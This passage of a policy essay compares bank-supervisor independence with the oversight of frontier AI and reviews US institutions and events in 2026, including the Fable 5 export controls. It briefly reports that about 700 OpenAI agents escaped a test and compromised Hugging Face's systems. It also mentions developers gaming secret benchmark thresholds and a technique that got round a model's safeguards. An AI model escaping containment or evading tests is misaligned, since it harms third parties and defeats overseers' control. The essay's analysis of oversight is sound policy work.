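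In the spring of 1987 the Board also lacked the means to act. The fund that insured thrift deposits was short of money, and the Board's power to take over a state-chartered thrift like Lincoln had lapsed, so some delay was likely anyway. But the Board needed one bill from Congress to fix both problems, and Black says Keating threatened to have the senators block it. Nobody can say how much of the $2.6 billion an earlier seizure would have saved, because Lincoln had made many of its bad investments by then.

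The Bank Board was legally an independent agency throughout, but Keating could still influence it through appointments to the Board and through its dependence on Congress for money and powers.

### Asia, and a test from American history

Quintyn and Taylor collected similar cases from the financial crises of the 1990s. In Indonesia, supervisors were reluctant to act against well-connected banks, especially those linked to President Suharto's family. When the crisis came in 1997, officials, allegedly on the president's direct instructions, overrode the central bank's procedures for deciding which troubled banks should get emergency loans. After Suharto fell, a committee of ministers meddled in the work of the agency restructuring the banks.

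South Korea's problem was mostly organisational. The finance ministry supervised specialised banks and non-bank lenders, and its weak supervision encouraged the non-bank lenders to take excessive risks. Japan's supervisors were also part of the finance ministry, but Quintyn and Taylor thought the supervisors had probably faced little direct pressure to keep weak banks open. They put more blame on secrecy and a widespread belief that the government would cover the banks' debts. Haggard and MacIntyre (1999), in *The Politics of Moral Hazard*, likewise found that the expectation of rescue had encouraged risk-taking in Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand. Removing politicians from supervision would not by itself have ended that expectation.

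These cases make interference look harmful, but Quintyn and Taylor chose them because there had been a crisis. The cases don't show how often politicians interfere without causing a crisis, or how often independent supervisors fail.

A better test comes from the early twentieth century, when some American states put previously independent bank regulators under the governor's supervision. *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability* finds that, after this change, fewer of the banks under the governor's authority failed during campaigns for governor. Failures did not fall during campaigns for other offices. They also did not fall among nationally chartered banks, which answered to federal regulators, so a temporary improvement in the local economy is an unlikely explanation. Regulators probably put off closing banks until after the vote. The delay brought a short-term benefit, since fewer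 businesses went bankrupt during the campaigns, which helps explain why a governor would want it.

### What happens to bad loans

Fraccaroli and colleagues looked for a similar pattern across countries in a 2020 paper covering more than 3,000 banks in about 40 countries from 1999 to 2019. They measured stability mainly by the share of a bank's loans that were non-performing, roughly meaning that the borrower had stopped repaying on time. They tested whether this share was lower in the year after a reform that made the supervisor more independent. They controlled for each bank's size, efficiency, liquidity and capital, and for each country's growth, inflation and credit. They also gave each bank and each country its own baseline, so that a country would not look well supervised just because it defined bad loans loosely.

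After a reform, the share of bad loans was 2.8 percentage points lower. For example, a bank that would otherwise have had 8% bad loans would have 5.2%. The results were similar when the analysis excluded the United States, or when it excluded Greece and Indonesia, where bad loans were unusually common. Banks also became more efficient and were no less profitable, but they lent less.

A fall of that size within a year seems very quick to result from a change in who appoints the supervisor. Many of the reforms came in 2011 and 2012, probably in response to the global financial crisis, and governments may have cleaned up their banks at the same time. The statistical model controls for changes common to all countries in a given year, but not for a clean-up only in the countries that reformed.

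The version published in 2025 relies less on the timing of reforms. It scores the laws of 98 countries on questions such as these:

- Who appoints and removes the head of the agency? The score is 0 if the government does it alone and 1 if only independent bodies are involved.
- How long is the head's term? Three years or less scores 0, and more than six scores 1.
- Does the supervisor need the government's approval to issue binding rules?
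- Does it need the government's approval for its budget?

Sowerbutts reports that each extra unit on the index is associated with 0.4 percentage points fewer bad loans. This suggests a smaller benefit than the earlier figure of 2.8, though the two are not directly comparable because the earlier figure measured the effect of any reform, large or small. An index of central bank independence showed no such relationship. The team's World Bank summary, *Does the political independence of banking regulators and supervisors improve financial stability?*, adds that the link between supervisors' independence and fewer bad loans holds for state-owned and private banks, and for banks with and without political connections. It also holds under a statistical technique meant to rule out that stable banking leads to independence instead of the reverse.

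The relationship disappeared when Fraccaroli and colleagues replaced their index with other researchers' measures of supervisory independence. They argue that the other measures are flawed, for example because one counts a supervisor's legal liability as a lack of independence. This criticism is reasonable, but their result would be stronger if several indexes supported it. The link is also less certain in systemic banking crises, when supervision matters most.

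The usual problem with bad-loan figures probably makes the estimate understate the benefit of independence. A supervisor who practises forbearance, choosing not to act on a known problem, may let banks report bad loans as good ones. Banks in countries where politicians pressure supervisors would then look healthier than they are.

The index records laws, though, not behaviour. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, scores fairly low because the finance ministry oversees it and approves its budget, yet the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found no evidence that the ministry had influenced its decisions. Turkey's supervisor had strong legal independence, but the IMF saw several ways the government might influence it.

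### Powerful supervisors and corrupt lending

Research on the powers of supervisors is much less encouraging. *Bank Regulation and Supervision*, by Barth, Caprio and Levine, compared bank regulation in 107 countries and raised "a cautionary flag" about relying too heavily on direct government supervision. Banking worked best where the rules forced banks to disclose accurate information and gave private investors the means and incentive to discipline them. The Minneapolis Fed's review, *Rethinking Bank Regulation*, notes that their later book still attaches significant caveats to its main findings.

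*Bank Supervision and Corporate Finance* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2003) examined almost 5,000 companies that borrow from banks, across 49 countries. Where supervisors had strong powers to monitor banks directly, companies tended to find it harder to raise money and relied more on special connections and corruption to get it. *Bank Supervision and Corruption in Lending* (Beck and colleagues, 2005) used data on more than 2,500 firms in 37 countries and found that giving supervisors more power did not make bank lending more honest.

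Barth and colleagues contrasted two theories of regulation that help explain this. In the "helping hand" view, governments regulate to correct market failures, while in the "grabbing hand" view, they regulate to reward their supporters. A supervisor who can punish a bank for reckless lending can also punish it for refusing a loan to a minister's friend.

These findings conflict with the case for independence less than they seem to. A supervisor's power is what she may do to a bank, and her independence is her freedom from political influence in doing it. If the harm comes from politicians using a powerful supervisor for their own ends, that is a reason to make her independent. The two groups of researchers also studied different outcomes. A strict supervisor could reduce bad loans while making it harder for firms to borrow, which would fit the fall in lending that Fraccaroli and colleagues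 found after reforms but would not explain the corruption.

Some of the conflict remains, however. Fraccaroli and colleagues found that independence helps less when a supervisor also has a great deal of power. According to the World Bank summary, independence "can even backfire" in that case, possibly because the banks capture the supervisor once politicians can no longer interfere. Giving a supervisor more of both may therefore do less good than the evidence on independence alone suggests.

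### The international standard

The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, requires independence in its *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), which serve in practice as the minimum standard worldwide. Principle 2 requires a supervisor to have both operational independence and adequate resources, including staff, along with sound governance and transparent processes. Its budget process must not undermine its autonomy, and the law must protect the supervisor. The supervisor must also account for its work and its use of resources.

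The IMF and the World Bank assess countries against these principles, and countries comply with this one least. Sowerbutts cites an IMF finding that 80% of countries fall short. Governments also seem to have lost interest in reform, since Fraccaroli and colleagues found no reforms from 2016 onwards in their 2020 sample.

Better laws might not be enough to secure independence. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, used biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to judge why governments had chosen particular central bank governors. Political motives became more common from the 1980s, particularly after reforms meant to protect governors from interference. Politically motivated appointments were associated with less independence in practice. This evidence concerns central banks, but governments could also choose the heads of supervisory agencies for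 political reasons. Keating used a similar tactic when he got his lawyer onto the Bank Board.

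## How far does the case for independence apply to AI oversight?

Applied to AI, the argument for an independent central bank is roughly as follows. A government will be reluctant to block a dangerous model once a company has built it, because jobs, investment and national prestige depend on the release. Companies expect this, so they spend too little on safety. An overseer protected from politicians could credibly threaten to block the model.

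Even if all of that is true, the case for independence also requires that people agree on the overseer's aim in advance and can tell whether the overseer has achieved it. The overseer needs some means of stopping a model, and its decisions must not mainly be about who gains and who loses.

### An invented example

The numbers here are made up. A developer can do safety work that costs it 2, and releasing its model earns it 10. The release does expected harm of 5 to the public if the developer skips the work, and no harm if it does the work. The government can block an unsafe model, but blocking costs it 8.

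Suppose the developer skips the work. The government must then choose between a harm of 5 from releasing the model and a loss of 8 from blocking it, so it allows the release. The developer can predict this. It earns 10 by skipping the work and 8 by doing it, so it skips the work and the public bears the harm.

Now suppose the decision belongs to an overseer who counts the loss from blocking as only 4. She would block an unsafe model, because 4 is less than 5. Skipping the work would then earn the developer nothing, so it does the work and earns 8. She never has to block anything, and society loses 2 instead of 5.

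Her unusual preferences serve the same purpose as those of Rogoff's inflation-averse central banker, and they have a similar drawback. Suppose 8 is also society's actual loss when a model is blocked, which can be less than the developer's 10 because some customers would buy from a rival instead. If a model has an expected harm of 5 and no safety work can fix it, releasing it would still be better for society, but the overseer blocks it and society loses 8 instead of 5. If half of all models are like this and the other half can be fixed for 2, the average loss under the overseer is 5, the same as under a government that never blocks. If more than half are unfixable, society is better off without her.

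An overseer who put the loss from blocking a model at 4.9 would deter the developer just as well and would block fewer models by mistake. One who put it at 1 would block a model with an expected harm of 1.5, even though society would very much want that model. The best appointee is therefore only slightly stricter than necessary, but finding that person requires a good estimate of the harm.

### Would politicians give way?

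The US government acted quickly to block a model in June 2026. The developer Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter against the technique that worried officials.

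So the political drawbacks of blocking don't always deter politicians, at least when they see an immediate threat to national security. But the order came during what Axios called a "bitter four-month standoff" between the administration and Anthropic, which the Defense Department had earlier labelled a "supply-chain risk", according to Fortune (2026). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the government never published the order or stated its legal basis. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the standoff influenced it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that two other officials, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, soon pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

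In the example, a government might put the cost of blocking at 8 for a company it likes and at 2 for a company it is fighting with. It would allow the first company's model despite expected harm of 5, and block the second company's model over expected harm of 3. Developers would have a reason to build good relations with the government. Fortune reported that after the recall, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its models before release and to set up research teams to keep them in line with government priorities. These promises may have made the models safer, but a company might make similar promises in response to a purely political threat.

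Bank supervisors face similar pressure over particular firms, as the Lincoln Savings case showed. I expect favouritism to be at least as good a reason for making an AI overseer independent as the leniency in the monetary models.

### Would developers skip the work?

There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they talk to ministers directly, so they can probably predict a government's behaviour better than millions of workers and employers can predict inflation.

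*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator, a company that makes a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist that adapts it for some use. In the model, weak safety standards that applied only to the specialist could backfire. Suitable standards for both firms acted as a commitment device and left both better off, with safer and better-performing products. But the model assumes strict penalties for breaking the standard, so it shows what a credible threat can achieve, not whether a government would carry it out.

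Developers also have their own reasons to do safety work. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had government testers, private organisations and its own staff spend thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). If an unsafe release in the example cost the developer 3 in lost customers, the developer would pay 2 for the safety work even without an overseer. Nobody seems to have measured well how much safety work companies skip because they expect leniency, so this part of the argument is plausible but untested.

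### Tucker's tests

People often defend independent AI oversight by saying that politicians don't understand the technology. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks this is a bad reason. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he points out that experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. He thinks the best reason to insulate officials is that they can keep a promise the public widely supports but politicians would be tempted to break.

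Tucker's book *Unelected Power* (2018) sets seven conditions for handing a policy to an independent agency, and Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them. AI oversight meets few of the conditions clearly.

| Tucker's condition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| The goal can be specified | Partly, for narrow dangers such as biological weapons |
| Society's preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | The cost could be enormous, but preferences are unsettled |
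| Politicians have trouble committing to a policy | Probably |
| The instruments should work, and there are experts outside the agency | Doubtful instruments; many of the experts work for developers |
| The agency won't make big choices about distribution, values or political power | Only with a narrow mandate |
| The legislature can oversee the agency | Hard when findings are secret |
| Public esteem can bind officials to the goal | Possibly, though well-paid jobs at developers pull the other way |

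Even proposals that try to be narrow have trouble defining their goal. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have the US centre evaluate models for "severe" risks, including cyber attacks, weapons and loss of human control. In a line-by-line commentary of the same title, Khan (2026) notes that the plan never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term. She adds that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of an incident that firms must report.

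Measurement is harder still. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon outgrow the tests, results often lack a margin of error, and a developer may change a model after it is certified. Khan finds no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

Inaccurate tests weaken the overseer's threat. Suppose the overseer's test in the invented example gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. A developer that does the safety work passes 80% of the time and earns 8 − 2 = 6 on average. One that skips it passes 20% of the time and earns 2 on average. The developer still does the work, but the overseer blocks one safe model in five. If the test is wrong 40% of the time, both choices earn 4 on average, so the threat gives the developer no reason to do the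 work.

Success is hard to measure in bank supervision too, but Money and Banking supports independence for the Federal Reserve's work on financial stability, because politicians have trouble committing to policy in that area as well. Tucker suggested that a legislature could state how often it would tolerate a financial crisis. A similar target for AI would be much harder to check, because there have been many banking crises to learn from but no AI catastrophe.

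An overseer also needs effective powers. Britain's institute cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system. Even a legal power to block a release may come too late. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that it is extremely hard to verify that a developer has deleted a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it may take only a few. On this view, an overseer whose power begins at release has a much weaker tool than a central bank's control of interest rates.

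### Jobs, power and a narrow mandate

Blocking a model hurts its developer and customers and helps rivals. Over time, decisions about AI could also affect which workers lose their jobs and which governments or companies gain power. Central banks redistribute too, but most people don't think of redistribution as the purpose of monetary policy.

One solution is to limit the overseer to a few catastrophic risks. Khan agrees that this makes the job more manageable. But it leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses, and she notes that the omission is convenient for developers. Nguyen and colleagues think the public would not trust a body that examined only what companies and security agencies fear. The case for independence is strongest when the mandate is narrow, but a narrow mandate may also reduce public support for the overseer.

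A broad mandate has its own problems. Tucker's example of excessive delegation is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American agency with vague, conflicting objectives and a single head. An overseer told to make AI "safe and beneficial" would look more like that bureau than a central bank. I think responsibility for job losses and inequality should stay with elected politicians, who can tax the winners and compensate the losers.

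### Which tasks suit officials?

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2004) uses a formal model to address the same question. In the model, results depend on the decision-maker's ability and effort, but the public sees only the results. A politician wants results good enough for re-election, while an official wants to look talented because that helps her career.

If people differ greatly in their ability to do a task, good results are stronger evidence of talent, so the official works harder. The politician works less hard, because his chance of re-election depends more on ability, which he can't change. People presumably do differ greatly in their ability to test frontier models. The 2007 version, Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, adds that both work less hard when results are hard to observe. Poor measurement is therefore a problem for AI oversight,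 but in this model it isn't a reason to prefer politicians.

Lobbying is another reason to give decisions to officials rather than politicians. An interest group can legally influence a politician through campaign donations, whereas it would usually have to bribe an official. But Alesina and Tabellini acknowledge that a company can later offer a technical expert a lucrative job, which is an obvious risk in AI.

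In the model, politicians do better than officials when the public may change its mind about the goal, because an official keeps pursuing the goal the law gave her while a politician has to follow the voters. The example given is American foreign policy before and after 11 September 2001. The public's goals for AI may change too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the mandate of Britain's institute changed twice in 15 months, as its focus moved from broad AI safety to national security.

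Politicians also do better where a policy has to be combined with others or where losers need compensation. For redistribution, the 2007 version finds that officials can do well if the law can clearly define "fair". In India, a non-political commission followed stated equity goals more closely than a commission of politicians did when dividing money among the states. Nobody has written a comparable formula for sharing the gains and losses from AI.

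The two economists also asked which tasks politicians would choose to delegate. They concluded that politicians would hand over the tasks most likely to go wrong, so that somebody else gets the blame, and keep the tasks that attract donations. A government might therefore give an AI overseer responsibility for accidents but keep control of the most valuable releases.

### The case for political control

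OpenAI's blueprint argues that representative government, not any one company, should make choices about the pace of AI. I find this persuasive for decisions about how much benefit to give up for safety, because voters can remove a minister who gets the balance wrong but not a commissioner. But OpenAI's plan gives elected officials little control over releases. The US centre could recommend changes but not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. As Khan points out, lawmakers also need the capacity to develop policy themselves, or they will just approve what companies propose.

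A second argument is that governments have classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers. An overseer without them might miss a model's most dangerous abilities. Its findings could also be national secrets, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the overseer would be a prime target for spies. These are good reasons for it to work closely with security agencies, but they don't require politicians to control its findings. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group with security clearances pass on intelligence to improve the tests, without the government writing them. Khan cautions that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for such work don't yet exist in usable form.

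Political control seems most valuable in an emergency. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing where they came from, and OpenAI took four days to work out that they were its own, according to Perez. A faster or larger attack might require orders to several AI companies, cloud providers and foreign governments at once. A president can give or arrange such orders, but a testing commission can't.

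Tucker's principles allow politicians to override the agency, provided the law states this power and they disclose its use to the legislature and the public. The order against Fable 5 fell well short of these conditions. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

Finally, some people think that being close to the president would bring an overseer prominence and money, but there is little sign of the money so far. Congress, not the president, sets the US centre's budget. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. Representative Jay Obernolte thought it needed closer to $100 million a year. The White House's request for informal reports, which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described as recent in November, came too late for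 this budget to be a fair test of whether closeness brings money.

Closeness may also reduce the centre's public influence. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to White House officials about reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its test findings, and asked them to allow publication where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) recommends that the centre both carry out the administration's priorities and be protected from political turnover. The centre seems unlikely to have both for long, because the next president will have different priorities.

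### Splitting the decision

As an intermediate option, politicians could decide how much risk to tolerate, while a protected body tests models and publishes what it finds. Alesina and Tabellini (2004) support both parts of this arrangement. They recommend that politicians set an unelected official's goal when public preferences are uncertain. They also find that such an official can discourage short-sighted policy just by telling voters what the government is doing. The European Commission did something like this when it drew attention to countries' excessive deficits, even when no fine followed.

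In the invented example, suppose a protected body announces that a model is unsafe, so voters will blame the government for any harm. If this raises the government's loss from allowing the release from 5 to 9, the government will prefer to block it, for a loss of 8. The developer then does the safety work, even though the body itself has no power to block the release. If the findings stay secret, the government's loss from allowing the release remains 5 and nothing changes.

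This works less well if the harm would occur after the government has left office. A legislature could address that by having a bad finding automatically block the release unless a minister publicly overrode it. The minister would then have to take responsibility before the harm occurred.

The body would need independence from both AI companies and governments, since either can have a stake in the results of its tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by the companies or by evaluators they have chosen. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues, in the context of policing, that a testing body should also be independent of the parts of government that have staked political capital on AI raising productivity.

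### Can testers find facts without judging risk?

The case for independence applies to AI oversight only up to a point. Tucker doesn't believe in a neat division between politics and administration, and the dispute over Fable 5 shows why. Anthropic agreed that the technique had made the model identify some software vulnerabilities, but argued that these were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any such technique. The government evidently thought the problem serious enough to justify a recall. A protected body could have published what the model did, since that is a matter of fact. How the model compares with its competitors is also a matter of fact, but somebody has to decide whether that is the right comparison. If several companies have already released something dangerous, one more release adds little risk, yet the total may still be unacceptable.

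A limit set by politicians must also be turned into a test. Suppose a legislature said that no model may create more than a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. No current test produces such a number. Testers would have to decide how many amateurs to recruit, how long to let them work with the model, and how much improvement in their results would breach the limit. The legislature could instead set the limit in terms of the test, for example by allowing amateurs' success rate to rise by at most ten percentage points. Politicians would then be making a technical choice they probably don't understand, and a better test might make it obsolete within months.

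The testers will therefore have to make some judgements about risk, and it matters whether other people can see them. An independent body could publish its method, its margin of error and the result under more than one comparison, while keeping dangerous details secret. It could also propose which test score corresponds to the tolerated level of risk, and have elected officials approve the proposal before anyone knows which company's model will fail.

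## How independent are today's AI oversight bodies?

Most government bodies that test or supervise frontier AI are units inside a ministry or a larger agency. Politicians, or officials who answer to them, can usually replace the units' leaders and decide what the public sees. How much this matters depends on whether they use these powers, as they did repeatedly in the United States in 2026.

Four questions cover most of what Quintyn and Taylor meant by independence: who appoints and removes the head, who sets the budget, who can overrule a finding, and who controls publication. The answers below are approximate and current as of early December 2026.

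| Body | Head | Budget | Who can overrule it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI) | Commerce Department; no secure term | Congress | Its findings are advisory, so officials can disregard them | Administration officials, who ordered a halt in June |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its ministry | Its ministry, from money Parliament votes | Its findings are advisory | The institute, under ministers |
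| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission, within the EU budget | The Commission takes the formal decisions; EU courts review them | Commission |
| National authorities under the EU's AI Act | Each member state | Each member state | Courts, but not ministers | The authority, within secrecy rules |
| California's emergency services office and attorney general | Governor picks the first; voters elect the second | Legislature and governor | Courts decide on penalties | The office, in anonymised summaries from 2027 |
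| New York's office in its financial regulator | Governor picks the regulator's head, with the state Senate's consent | Mostly levies on the firms the regulator supervises | Courts decide on penalties | The office, in annual reports |

The US centre's formal position has hardly changed since 2023, but its treatment has changed a great deal.

### From AISI to CAISSI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after President Biden signed an executive order on safe AI. The institute's position depended on the executive branch from the start. It made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

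President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the emphasis moved from safety towards standards and innovation. This was a change of goal, which Debelle and Fischer think elected politicians should decide. The events of 2026 are harder to defend on those grounds, because they affected who ran the centre and whether it could publish.

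In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes the report of the invitation to a senior Commerce official who spoke to The Information. If the official is right, the White House was helping to run the centre about half a year before the public heard of it.

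The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Since then, the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also been its acting director, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. An acting director with another full-time job is poorly placed to resist pressure from above.

The halt to publication came between these two departures. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story, describing the halt as a pause while agencies carried out the president's new executive order on AI. The centre would keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.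 A White House spokeswoman answered that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

There is a reasonable case for a pause, because a detailed report on how well a model can hack might help hackers, and officials were worried at the time about models such as Anthropic's Mythos. But the centre could have left out the dangerous details, and the pause has lasted longer than its stated reason would suggest. Officials finished the testing framework, the part of the order most relevant to the centre, in August, but the centre was still not publishing in November.

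On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the government's vocabulary, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 12 October the centre had taken its present name, CAISSI. Not every agency made the change (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), although Trump had called people who avoid the new term "the enemy".

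A body's chain of command matters more to its independence than its name. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Reuters described Clayton's job as coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. That is a legitimate aim, but it gives him a reason to dislike a finding that would delay an American model.

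A week later, three of the centre's senior officials were reported to be moving to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. On 8 November, the Associated Press, relying on two anonymous former officials, described an informal version of the same arrangement.

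During the GPT-5.6 episode in June, companies did not know which agency was in charge, and a single chain of command might have helped. But the White House could have received the centre's results quickly without managing the people who produced them. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told the AP that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

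There is no public evidence that officials have altered findings to please the industry, which critics feared they would do. But now that publication has stopped, such evidence would be hard to find, and an honest centre would have no easy way to show that it was honest.

### What the June order set up

Before the order of 2 June, some officials compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs in America. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that both a May draft and the final text ruled this out. Arguments inside the administration about how strict and compulsory the system should be delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios. The final version gives the government up to 30 days to review a model, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft.

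The White House order, formally Executive Order 14409, describes a process with several steps:

1. Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyber attacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that has agreed to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
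4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role in designing the benchmark. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that is very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

The NSA director thus both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this combination because no outsider can catch a mistake. It also objects that the order sets no criteria for trusted partners, so a rejected firm can't show that officials treated it unfairly.

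The federation proposes a modest remedy in which research centres that the government already funds, such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory, would act as outside assessors. They have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict work for others, so they don't depend on money from the developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The arrangement would add a second technical opinion without exposing the benchmark to America's rivals, but the assessors would be less independent of the government than of industry because much of their income would come from the Defense Department.

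The Congressional Research Service identified other gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money. It also gathers sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems, which would make those systems attractive to spies.

The finished framework might have settled some of these questions, but officials have kept it secret. Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark, because a developer could train a model to score just under a known threshold, and an enemy could learn what the NSA is looking for. There is much less reason to keep the procedure secret, because publishing who may see a model, how a developer can dispute a decision and what happens after a bad result would reveal very little that either could exploit.

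In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump also asked leading companies to join a voluntary pact of "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply, according to the AP.

### The Fable 5 export controls

The Commerce Department sent a letter on 12 June that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ten days after the president signed an order promising a voluntary system. The letter's ban on foreign nationals included Anthropic's foreign employees.

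The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use under export rules to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

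The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The letter nevertheless required a licence for almost everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, whatever their country. Commerce did not explain in the letter what military-intelligence uses it had in mind. It also relied on a law that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

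It is also unclear whether letting somebody use a model counts as exporting it. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department's own rules treat cloud computing as a service outside export control and don't count potential access alone as a release of technology.

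Commerce could reply that a rival can send a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that engineers can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, and the deemed-export rules still exempt finished programs. Lawfare was less critical of the government, finding that the order had at least a facially plausible legal basis, unlike the earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

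The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon reported a way around the model's safeguards and Anthropic did not respond seriously. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique mostly meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that recalling every model with a similar weakness would stop nearly all new releases.

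Lutnick might have overruled the government testers who had examined Fable 5 before its launch, or he might have acted on their advice after they saw something new. The public cannot know which, because nobody has published the testers' view.

The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. DW reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

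One cabinet member therefore imposed the ban, judged whether the safeguards were good enough, chose who could have early access and negotiated the terms of release. A court was the only outside check. Even if all his decisions were correct, other developers learned little from them about how to avoid the same treatment. As an easy improvement, Just Security suggested that Commerce publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would resolve it and whether other companies' models had the same weakness.

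Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the White House's insistence a week later that companies need no approval. A White House official told Axios that the June order bars mandatory licensing, but the order provides only that its section on frontier models does not authorise a licensing scheme. Another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, including export control, which works by requiring licences.

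### OpenAI and a request without a legal order

The government cited no legal power when it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

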